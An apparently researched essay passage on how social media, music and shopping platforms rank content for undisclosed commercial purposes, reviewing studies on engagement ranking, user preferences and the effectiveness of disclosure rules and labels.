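Users might guess the purpose of some of X's published rules. X boosts a few posts from small accounts to give them a chance to be seen, and it lowers the score of each additional post by the same author. Another rule serves advertisers. After posts are ranked, the default program for inserting advertisements can rearrange ordinary posts so that advertisements appear only beside brand-safe material. X has published this rule, but users would learn of it only by reading the code or reading about it.

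*What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the August release, lists what X held back, including the instructions given to its content classifiers, the ranking model's live parameters, the advertising auction and several numerical cutoffs. X is now more open about its ranking objective than the other large platforms, but it had not yet kept Musk's promise to publish everything. An audit would be needed to check whether X runs the code it published.

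### Songs that pay in royalties

Engagement weights serve the operator indirectly, by keeping people on a site that sells advertising. With sponsored placement, someone pays for the position itself.

Spotify's Discovery Mode, announced in November 2020, lets artists and record labels pay to influence recommendations without an upfront fee. They choose songs to promote, and Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms behind Radio and Autoplay, which keep music going after a listener's own selection ends, and behind some personalised mixes. In return, Spotify takes 30% of the recording royalties that those songs earn in those places. A song that would have earned $100 there earns $70, so it needs about 43% more plays to break even.

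Members of the US Congress warned in 2021 that this could become a race to the bottom. If every label enrolled every song, no label would gain an advantage over the others, and all would receive 30% less.

Spotify tells listeners on a page of its website that commercial considerations may influence recommendations. It gives Discovery Mode as an example and mentions the commission. But a listener who hears a song on Radio cannot tell from this page whether that song is enrolled.

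In November 2025, a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, filed a proposed class action over this gap in a federal court in New York. Capolongo called Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice in which record companies secretly paid radio stations to play their records, and argued that Spotify presents its recommendations as a reflection of each listener's taste when commercial deals help to shape them. Spotify called the claims "nonsense" and said that Discovery Mode does not buy plays or affect playlists compiled by its editors, and that the company discloses the feature in the app and on its website.

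A song that gets a bonus in Spotify's ranking formula has an advantage over an equally suitable song without one. Spotify is right that it guarantees nobody a play, but that is true of any ranking bonus. The comparison with payola is less exact, because radio stations kept the payments secret and Spotify has published the terms. However, Spotify's notice is general and appears away from the music, so its value depends on how many listeners see it.

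### Amazon's own products and its advertisers

A search on Amazon can return products that other companies sell, products that sellers have paid to promote, and Amazon's own products. Amazon marks the paid ones "Sponsored". The dispute is about what else affects the order of the results.

In September 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had changed its search algorithm to favour products more profitable for the company. According to the report, Amazon's lawyers had objected to putting profit into the formula directly, so engineers tested the algorithm against a measure of profit and added variables that correlated with it. Amazon denied that it had changed its ranking criteria to include profitability. The two accounts may be compatible, because a formula that doesn't include profit can still favour profitable goods if its designers chose its variables for that effect.

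In 2021, the news organisation The Markup examined 3,492 popular Amazon searches and found that Amazon often placed its own brands, and products sold only on its site, above competitors with better ratings and more reviews. Using only whether a product belonged to that group, The Markup could predict whether it came first about seven times out of ten. Amazon replied that it did not favour its own brands in search results, and that it regarded the slots labelled "featured from our brands" as merchandising. The pattern suggests that Amazon favoured these products, but The Markup could not see the sales and delivery records that might have justified their placement.

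The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has had access to Amazon's internal records, sued the company with 17 states in September 2023 for illegally maintaining a monopoly. They allege that Amazon favoured its own products in its search results over ones it knew to be better, and that it filled the results with advertisements that had little to do with the search. Amazon's staff called such advertisements "defects". According to the complaint, Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told executives to accept more of them because advertising brought in more money than the company lost by making search worse.

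Amazon said the lawsuit was "wrong on the facts and the law". It said the practices at issue had helped competition and given shoppers lower prices and faster delivery. In 2024, a judge let most of the case proceed, and the court later scheduled a trial for February 2027.

If the allegation about defects is true, the "Sponsored" label would be an incomplete disclosure. Shoppers would learn from it that a seller paid for the position, but not that Amazon had lowered its standard of relevance because doing so earned it more. They might reasonably assume that a paid result still had to match their search.

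Amazon has changed since the 2019 and 2021 reports. It has dropped many of its own brands, and in the EU, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, now forbids it from ranking its own products more favourably than rivals' products.

### Posts that staff push by hand

An operator can also bypass its own ranking formula. In January 2023, Forbes reported that employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could push individual videos into people's For You feeds until they reached a set number of views. Staff called this "heating". TikTok had told users that the feed was based on their interests, and heated videos carried no label.

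According to internal documents that Forbes obtained, heated videos accounted for around 1% to 2% of all daily video views. TikTok had used heating to court influencers and brands by giving their videos large audiences, and some employees had broken its rules by heating their own accounts or those of people close to them. A brand whose first videos did well would have had no reason to suspect that TikTok had arranged this.

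TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos. A spokesperson said that this helped to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. The spokesperson also said that only a few people in the United States could approve videos for promotion there, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds. This figure counts videos, while the much larger one in the documents counts views. If both were right for the same feed, a heated video would have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one. The figures may well refer to different countries or years, so this calculation only illustrates how a tiny share of videos could have a noticeable effect.

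Heating is the clearest example in the record of an undisclosed intended function. TikTok's staff deliberately chose the videos, which changed the feed, and users had no way to know. Whether it would have mattered to them probably depends on why staff chose a video. Few people would mind the company giving a new musician a chance, but more might object to being shown a video as part of a sales pitch to an advertiser.

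The case of Elon Musk's posts is more doubtful. In February 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk became angry when President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got far more views than his own. Current and former employees told Platformer that about 80 engineers worked on the problem, and that Twitter then changed its code to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000 and let them bypass filters that normally keep one person from dominating a feed. Many users noticed at the time that Musk's posts filled their feeds.

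Musk denied the reported boost a few days later. He wrote that a review of his likes and views over six months showed the reports were false. He blamed a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as original posts.

The code that Twitter published six weeks later added to the suspicion because it contained a label called "author_is_elon", next to others for Republicans and Democrats. Twitter deleted the labels the same day. One commenter quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* concluded that the system treated these groups as special cases, and Wiedemann has also taken the earlier code as evidence of a preference for Musk's posts. The label is weak evidence of such a preference, because Twitter's engineers said they used the labels to measure how often the feed served posts from each group, and counting posts does not raise their ranking.

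The published code cannot rule out a boost to Musk's posts either, since it does not show what ran in February. Some kind of boost is likely, because the employees' account is detailed and fits what users saw. The claims about its size and duration come from anonymous sources. X has since replaced the whole ranking system, so the episode is not evidence of how it treats Musk's posts today.

### The cases sorted by disclosure

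The table covers what ordinary users could have learned while each practice was happening. A case counts as disputed if the company denies the practice itself, and as partly disclosed if users could find some of the truth without a leak.

| Case | What users could learn | What the company left out or denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Undisclosed** | | |
| Facebook's emoji weights, from 2017 (since changed) | That the feed responded to their activity | An angry reaction counted as five likes |
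| TikTok's heating, reported in 2023 | That the feed reflected their interests | Staff pushed chosen videos, some to win over brands |
| **Partly disclosed** | | |
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", 2018 (since changed) | That posts which started conversations would rise | The point values, and the fall in engagement that prompted the change |
| TikTok's formula, reported in 2021 | Which signals the feed used | The goal of more frequent and longer use |
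| Twitter's engagement weights, 2023 (replaced) | The weights, once Twitter had published them | The trained models and the data behind them |
| Twitter's boost for subscribers, 2023 (replaced) | That subscribers' replies got priority | The boost to their other posts, until the code release |
| X's ranking since August 2026 | The weights and many of the rules | Classifier instructions, live model parameters and the advertising auction |
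| Spotify's Discovery Mode, since 2020 | That some songs get a boost in return for a commission | Which songs those are |
| **Disputed** | | |
| Amazon's ranking by profit and of its own brands, reported from 2019 | Which results were sponsored | Amazon denies favouring profitable goods or its own brands in search |
| Amazon's irrelevant advertisements, alleged in 2023 | That the results were sponsored | Amazon rejects the FTC's case, including the claim that it knowingly made search worse |
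| The boost to Musk's posts, reported in 2023 (system replaced) | Nothing | Musk denies that any boost took place |

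## Do those purposes work against what users want?

Ranking posts by engagement serves the operator, but it could serve users just as well if people mostly respond to posts they are glad to have seen. On Twitter, where the evidence is best, this seems to be true of posts in general but not of political posts. The average differences are small, and the obvious alternative, showing the newest posts first, also has drawbacks.

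### Wanting something and wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which people simply find themselves with, from second-order desires, which they endorse on reflection. *Recommended Selves* illustrates the distinction with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She goes to work every day, so in one sense she wants to be a lawyer, but she regrets the choice and wishes she were a painter. Similarly, someone watching videos at midnight may want to see one more and also wish they didn't want to.

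A recommender learns mainly about the first kind of desire, because the viewer's wish to be asleep doesn't appear in the data unless it makes them close the app. The platforms' argument from revealed preference therefore applies only to the first kind.

Operators know about this gap and partly correct for it. *Recommended Selves* quotes a simplified ranking formula that subtracts points for probable clickbait and low-quality news. Many platforms also ask some users whether a post interested them, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the score. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts from seven large platforms agreed that using such surveys can make people more likely to keep coming back. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement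 still dominates the rankings.

### A model of temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turn this distinction into a formula. Each item has two values for a given user. Its enrichment, u, is the benefit the user gets from consuming it, and its temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. The user picks whichever option has the highest choice score:

choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

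Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The user can always choose something outside the platform, such as studying or going to bed. Ratings given afterwards follow the same formula with a higher λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they judge an item than when they choose it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a viewer has a λ of 0.25 when choosing and has these options for the evening:

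| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 7 | 4 | 4.75 |
| Clip of a celebrity quarrel | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Reading a novel (off the platform) | 6 | 3 | 3.75 |

If the app recommends only the documentary, the viewer reads the novel instead and gets an enrichment of 6. If it recommends only the science show, the viewer watches it and gets 7. If it recommends the clip, with or without the other two, the viewer watches the clip and gets 2. In most models of recommendation, an extra suggestion can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it, but in this one, adding the clip lowers the viewer's enrichment.

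A system trained on the viewer's choices would learn to recommend the clip. A system trained on ratings would do better but still miss the best option. With a λ of 0.75, the viewer would rate the documentary 6.5, the science show 6.25 and the clip 3.5, so the system would recommend the documentary, which the viewer would never watch.

The best recommendation also depends on what the user would do otherwise. Suppose the alternative to the app is online gambling, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 7, which gives a choice score of 5.5. Only the clip is tempting enough for the user to choose it over gambling, so it becomes the best recommendation. A feed that maximises engagement could therefore help one person and harm another with the same tastes.

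Anwar and colleagues prove that, within the model, the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user will do something else. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this strategy beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings. Those users behaved as the model assumes, so the simulations don't show how often real people give in to temptation. The researchers also used real film ratings, but had to reconstruct which films people had been offered. They think the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

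### Functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) tries to explain why such a gap would persist and spread. The paper defines functional misalignment as a systematic mismatch between what a system is optimised to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve.

According to this account, quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less between people, so a system trained to predict behaviour becomes best at predicting those reactions. The system's recommendations then influence what people do next, and that behaviour becomes its new training data. Across millions of users, this loop can produce effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between political groups.

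Lerman calls the misalignment "functional, not intended", so it differs from an undisclosed intended function. It can arise even when the operator has nothing to gain. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, a website ranked unknown songs by how often earlier visitors had downloaded them. Songs that got an early lead kept it, different songs became hits in otherwise identical groups, and popularity was a poor guide to quality.

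*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period can score better by changing its users' tastes into ones that are easier to satisfy. Those users might sincerely endorse their feeds, and asking them what they wanted would not reveal the change. This argument is about incentives and does not show that any platform's system has changed users' tastes in this way.

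### What Twitter users said about their tweets

Milli and colleagues studied whether Twitter's engagement ranking matched what users wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

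Overall, people liked the tweets the engagement ranking chose slightly more than those in the chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But they liked the ranking's political tweets less than the chronological list's, by 0.18. The ranking's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75. Across all topics, the tweets it chose made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also a little happier.

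Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, even though the engagement ranking did worse on users' stated preferences for political tweets. The temptation model would predict this combination.

The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by what each person said they wanted. The new lists contained less anger and partisan hostility, but mostly because they had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. A feed that follows people's stated wishes may therefore do little for public debate.

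The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. Only about 20 tweets per person were available for re-ranking. The question about each tweet takes a few seconds to answer, so the answers involve fairly little reflection.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about people's principles instead. In autumn 2024, they surveyed 715 American X users on 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to detect the same values in posts from accounts those users followed. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in the posts, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm tended to promote. Users followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the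 algorithm favoured the posts that fitted those values less well. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to did not, probably because people often reply in order to argue. Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply far more heavily than a like, so Twitter would have shown users more posts from opponents they argued with. The evidence is thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test. X has since reduced the relative weight of replies, so any such effect may be weaker now. Some users may also, on reflection, value the time they spend arguing.

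### Switching the algorithm on and off

Both studies treat the accounts a person follows as that person's own choice. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

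Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved users' views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm off did not move views back, probably because people shown posts by conservative activists had started following them and kept seeing their posts in either feed. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default.

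Users choose which accounts to follow, but they might never have chosen some of them without an algorithm's recommendation. A list of followed accounts therefore partly reflects earlier recommendations, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about their own baseline.

The algorithm also showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. About two-thirds of the participants who started on the algorithmic feed said they used X for hard news, so it seems a poor match for what they wanted. But neither switch had a significant effect on self-reported wellbeing or on hostility between supporters of different parties.

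An older experiment, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, shows how an algorithm can benefit users. Guess and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which Meta's ranking had evidently been limiting. The researchers detected no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may be because an algorithm continues to influence users after it is turned off.

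The drop in time is hard to interpret, because people may have escaped a temptation or may have found the feed duller and less useful. The slight overall preference for Twitter's engagement ranking in the 2023 audit suggests that personalised selection has some value to users. In the X experiment, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, but this is weaker evidence because X had made that feed the default.

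### Changing a feed from outside

Switching to a chronological feed changes everything about a ranking at once. Researchers can make narrower changes without the platform's help by using browser extensions that intercept a feed and reorder it before the user sees it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X with 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms, and a browser extension moved those posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. After a week, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The first group also reported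 less anger while scrolling, by 5 points out of 100, but the survey afterwards showed no such difference.

About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. A ranking can evidently change how angry people feel without most of them noticing, which limits how much operators can infer from a lack of complaints.

The 2024 manuscript reported no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked posts. In the version later published in *Science*, people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave slightly fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

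The largest experiment of this kind ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

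Users rated their experience 0.038 standard deviations lower with the new feeds, mainly because of two of them, one that added news and one that swapped political posts for others that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility without a significant fall in ratings. The researchers chose the goal of reducing hostility for society's sake, and people may reasonably want something else from Reddit.

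The effects on time were mixed. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The increase on X means that its existing ranking was not the best possible one for holding people's attention. At least on X, a feed that is better for society need not reduce the time people spend there. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post would also adapt to the new ranking.

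### Harm and wrongdoing

None of these experiments can show by itself that an operator has wronged anyone, partly because it is hard to trace an effect to a purpose. A chronological feed drops at once the weights on likes and replies, the penalties for junk and the posts from strangers, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. The experiments also do not test paid placement. Milli and colleagues left advertisements out of their audit, so the Australian court's estimate of consumers' losses in the Trivago case remains better evidence on that point.

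Experiments on users cannot establish intent either. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, but Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar tilt after Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, before Musk owned the company. Training on engagement could have produced the tilt without anyone intending it. An operator's response to its own tests is more informative. If a company sees that users' survey answers differ from their clicks and keeps ranking by clicks, critics such as Klenk have good evidence that it is indifferent to its users' reasons.

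A hidden purpose can also be harmless. Suppose a bookshop's website secretly favours publishers that pay it, and its customers enjoy those books as much as the ones it would otherwise have shown them. An experiment would find no loss to customers, but the shop would still be in the wrong under the deception view.

Conversely, a feed can do harm even when nothing about it is hidden. "Newest first" is about as open as a ranking rule can be, and in 2020 it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

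The small averages could also hide large effects on a minority of users. A fall in satisfaction of 0.18 standard deviations could mean that everyone is slightly less happy with their political posts, or that a tenth of users are less happy by 1.8 standard deviations and the rest are unaffected. In the first case, most people would not mind much. In the second, a minority would have the serious complaint that Nys and Engelen describe, that a company is stirring up desires they want to be rid of. The wellbeing averages could hide a similar minority, and they come from adults, so they cannot settle Lerman's claims about teenagers. Platforms could look for such a minority in their own records, which follow the same people for years. Outside researchers would need much larger samples than they have had so far.

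## Does disclosure inform users?

Lawmakers have used disclosure more than any other remedy for hidden purposes in rankings, partly because it does not require changing the ranking itself. Disclosure works only if people notice and understand it. The evidence is fairly encouraging for short labels that mark a result as paid, but much less so for the longer explanations that most of the newer laws require.

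### What operators have to disclose

The main rules differ in what an operator must disclose and in how close to the ranking the disclosure has to appear:

| Rule | What the operator must disclose | Where | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC staff letters to search engines (2002, 2013) | That someone paid for a result | On or next to the result | People searching |
| EU consumer law on paid placement (since 2022) | That someone paid for a higher position | In the search results | Consumers |
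| EU consumer law on ranking (since 2022) | The main parameters that order products, and their relative importance | A section within easy reach of the results | Consumers |
| EU platform-to-business regulation (since 2020) | The main ranking parameters and why they matter | The terms and conditions | Sellers and other business users |
| DSA, Article 26 | That an item is an advertisement, whom it is for, who paid, and why this user is seeing it | On the advertisement or directly accessible from it | Users |
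| DSA, Article 27 | The recommender's main parameters and the reasons for their relative importance | The terms and conditions | Users |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms (since 2022) | The algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings | Any suitable public place | Users |
| Minnesota's social media law (since 2025) | How the platform assesses the quality of content, and how that counts in the ranking | The platform's website | The public |

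The American letters came out of a 2001 complaint by the campaign group Commercial Alert, which accused seven companies of putting advertisements into search results without saying so. In reply, FTC staff (2002) declined to recommend action but reasoned much as the deception view does. People had learned to expect results ordered by relevance, so a search engine that sold positions might mislead them unless it told them. The staff thought "Sponsored Links" was a step in the right direction and objected to vaguer labels such as "Spotlight" and "Resources". Some of the companies also used paid inclusion, in which a website pays to be in the search engine's index at all, and the staff thought none of them explained it adequately.

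According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the FTC had seen compliance decline by 2013. FTC staff wrote again, this time to shopping and travel sites as well. Under the new test, eWeek reported, a label had to be unambiguous, large enough to notice, and close to the result it described. Engle (2013), the FTC official responsible for advertising practices, asked specialised search sites in a covering letter to make clear when their results depended even partly on payment, as Trivago's results did. Both letters are guidance on a general ban on deceptive practices and create no new duty.

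European consumer law lists hiding a paid position in search results among the practices that are always unfair, and a higher commission can count as payment. But the rule applies only when somebody searches, so it doesn't cover a social feed or an autoplay queue, which people get without asking for anything in particular.

The platform-to-business regulation is meant to help businesses, such as hotels, understand why they rank where they do on a platform. It protects only business users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, whereas Article 27 of the DSA mainly protects consumers. The regulation's official guidelines call for more than a bare list of parameters, according to *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because newer laws overlap with much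 of it.

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the rules on advertising, describes Article 26 of the DSA as covering individual advertisements and Article 27 as covering how the recommender works in general. A user therefore sees the payer's name on the screen but has to read the terms and conditions to learn about the ranking. If posts boosted by a subscription count as advertisements, as BEUC has argued they may, X would have to mark each one.

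Article 27 also has a gap, because it requires operators to disclose "parameters", and an operator can list them all truthfully without naming the objective they serve. The invented network's bonus for advertisers is a harder case, because the network could argue that a bonus that lifts posts by only a few places is not one of the most significant criteria.

China's rules address undisclosed intended functions most directly, because they require companies to publish an algorithm's purpose. How much this reveals depends largely on whether the regulator accepts "to show users what they like" as an answer. Minnesota's law addresses an algorithm's objective indirectly, by requiring platforms to explain how they weigh judgments of quality alongside other signals. It also requires them to describe large experiments on their users, which could reveal much about what a company is trying to increase.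 American courts may limit how much of this disclosure a state can compel.

### What the platforms' explanations tell a reader

Instagram explains its ranking in what it calls system cards. In *Instagram Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, Meta writes that it orders posts "by predicting what you will find most valuable and relevant". A reader who stops there learns the stated purpose but not the ranking objective.

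Further down, the card lists ten predictions that feed into the score. They include how long the user will spend on a post, whether they will turn the sound on, and whether they will "enjoy" the post, which Meta infers from likes, comments, reshares and viewing time. The last is how likely the first post is to "keep you spending time in your Feed during this session". Meta deserves some credit for publishing this part of the objective, though users have to read a long way to find it. But the card gives no weights, so readers can't tell whether session length determines almost the entire ranking or only breaks ties.

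This card also covers only posts from accounts that the user follows. Meta is a little franker in its separate card for suggested posts, *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, which describes predicting what people are "most likely to be interested in or engage with". Neither card covers advertisements, so someone who wanted to understand a single screen of Instagram would have to read both and look elsewhere for the rest.

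In an introduction to its For You feed, TikTok explained that it gives each video a score estimating "how likely you are to interact" with it, and puts the highest-scoring videos in the feed. This is a reasonable, plain summary of the objective. A few paragraphs later, however, the company described a higher score as "a closer match to your preferences". It thereby presented the revealed preference argument, that people's behavior shows what they prefer, as a fact about the software, although critics dispute it.

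That introduction did not disclose the goal in TikTok's internal document of getting people to use the app longer and more often, or that chosen videos were promoted by hand, a practice called "heating". It listed being "impartial to the content it recommends" among the system's aims.

Other platforms are vaguer about the objective. YouTube tells users that its homepage relies mainly on their watch history, and that surveys help it to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". A careful reader can infer that watch time counts, but not how YouTube ranks videos when the two conflict. In a statement written to meet the standards of the DSA, the French video site Dailymotion promises an algorithm designed for exploration, "not to trap you in repetitive loops or filter bubbles". This describes what the company hopes for, perhaps sincerely, but a site that maximised viewing time could write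 the same sentence.

### Whether the explanations comply with the law

Article 27 requires the explanation to be in the terms and conditions. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, found that Instagram and TikTok had put theirs on separate pages linked from the terms, which may not satisfy the requirement. If it doesn't, the companies could comply by moving the explanations into the terms themselves, where even fewer people would see them. Verfassungsblog (2023) had already warned that even useful information might do little good if platforms hid it in their terms of service.

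The DSA also requires the largest platforms to hire independent auditors every year. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how the first round of audits dealt with recommenders. The law does not define "plain and intelligible language" and gives little guidance on which parameters count as "main", so several platforms gave their auditors their own definitions. TikTok defined its main parameters as "broad categories of signals", namely information about the user, the content and the user's interactions, none of which is a goal of the recommender.

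Facebook's auditors checked its explanation by speaking to management, reading the terms and the system cards, and examining a sample change to a recommender. X's auditors cut back their planned tests because they lacked access to the experts they needed. None of the published steps for checking these explanations involved asking users what they had understood, though parts of some reports are redacted.

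That omission fits the auditors' training. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and traces their methods to financial auditing, in which an auditor confirms that the right documents and controls exist and work at the time of the check. This approach suits ledgers but is a poor way to examine an explanation, because a page can exist, be up to date and contain no jargon, and still give readers the wrong idea.

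Explanations can also be false. TikTok lets users ask why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested this feature with automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. An account that had never commented on anything received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommendations. A real user would know that this was wrong, but could not check in the same way a generic explanation like "This video is popular in your country", which appeared routinely.

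Regulators have begun to press for better disclosure. In June 2025, the European Commission made legally binding a set of commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, which cover the transparency of its recommender and advertising systems, among other things. *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act* (Chapman, 2025) calls them precedent-setting. They may be, since binding commitments can settle details that Article 27 of the Act leaves open.

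### What users know about their feeds

In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues reported that 25 of the 40 Facebook users they interviewed had not known that an algorithm chose the posts in their News Feed. Some had assumed that when they never saw a friend's posts, the friend was hiding them. The researchers then showed participants what the algorithm had left out, and many were surprised or angry. In a follow-up months later, participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as they had been before, and some felt more in control of their feeds.

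Their dismay suggests that they had held an unspoken belief about the feed, though the study was small and the upset did not last.

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of American adults who used Facebook said they did not understand why it showed them some posts and not others. More people have surely realised since then that software ranks their feeds, if only because many apps now offer a "For you" tab next to a "Following" tab. But people who know that may still think the ranking exists only to please them.

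More recent evidence is mostly about how people react to explanations. In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people the kinds of "Why am I seeing this?" explanation that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X provide. Participants generally found them satisfactory, but many doubted that the platforms were telling them everything. Participants' existing understanding of algorithms mattered more to their ratings than the platform or the style of explanation did.

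This result is awkward for disclosure because it implies that the people who need explanations least like them most. The study also measured opinions, so a participant could rate an explanation as perfectly clear and still misunderstand the ranking. Judging by the record of the past decade, participants who suspected the platforms of withholding information were right.

### Labels on paid results

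Research on labels is more advanced because a label makes one simple claim, and researchers can check whether people understood it. The FTC's 2002 letter cites two early surveys. Consumers Union found that 60% of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list certain sites more prominently. In a survey commissioned by the BBC, 71% of British users did not know that advertisers could pay for better positions.

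Once they had learned of the practice, 80% of the people Consumers Union surveyed said it was important for search engines to disclose it. But 56% said that clear disclosure would make no difference to whether they used a search engine, while 30% said it would make them less likely to use it and 10% said more likely. The 30% is enough to meet the fourth condition for an undisclosed intended function.

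These figures measure what people knew in the early days of web search, before anyone labelled the results properly. Labels didn't entirely solve the problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC warns Google, Yahoo, and Bing against 'deceiving' users* quotes the FTC's 2013 letter on a survey in which nearly half of searchers did not distinguish the advertisements at the top of the page from the ordinary results. Search engines had marked these advertisements with background shading, but according to the letter, the shading had become less noticeable over the years.

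The wording of a label matters too. In an experiment published in 2012, Benjamin Edelman and Duncan Gilchrist changed the labels that some people saw on search advertisements from "Sponsored links" or "Ads" to "Paid Advertisements". Those people clicked on about a quarter fewer advertisements, and the effect was strongest among people with less education and little experience online. This suggests that a fair share of the clicks under the old labels came from people who had not realized that someone was paying for the link. It does not prove that the new label made people better off, since some of the lost clicks might have led to good products.

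The position of a disclosure also affects whether readers notice it. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tracked readers' eyes as they looked at advertisements written in the style of news articles. Only about 40% looked at a disclosure at the top of the page, compared with about 90% when it was in the middle of the text. Readers often go straight to the article and miss the top of the page, where designers tend to put such notices because it seems the most prominent place. In 2017, the FTC's staff published a study of 48 people in which fairly ordinary changes to the wording, position and contrast of labels made advertisements easier to recognise.

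Labels on influencers' posts have a different weakness, because the platform relies on the person posting to disclose the payment. The DSA requires platforms to let users declare that a post is commercial and to show that declaration to others. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports of eight large platforms on this duty and found significant variation in how they documented compliance. Even a platform that complied fully could not label a payment that the influencer did not disclose.

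### When disclosure makes advice worse

In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people who were told about their adviser's conflict of interest did worse than people who weren't, although disclosure would seem to help. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar, which they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. An adviser who had examined the jar closely gave each of them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. The researchers disclosed the incentive for high guesses to only some of the participants whose advisers had it.

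Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $20 when it was hidden from the guessers and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who had not been told.

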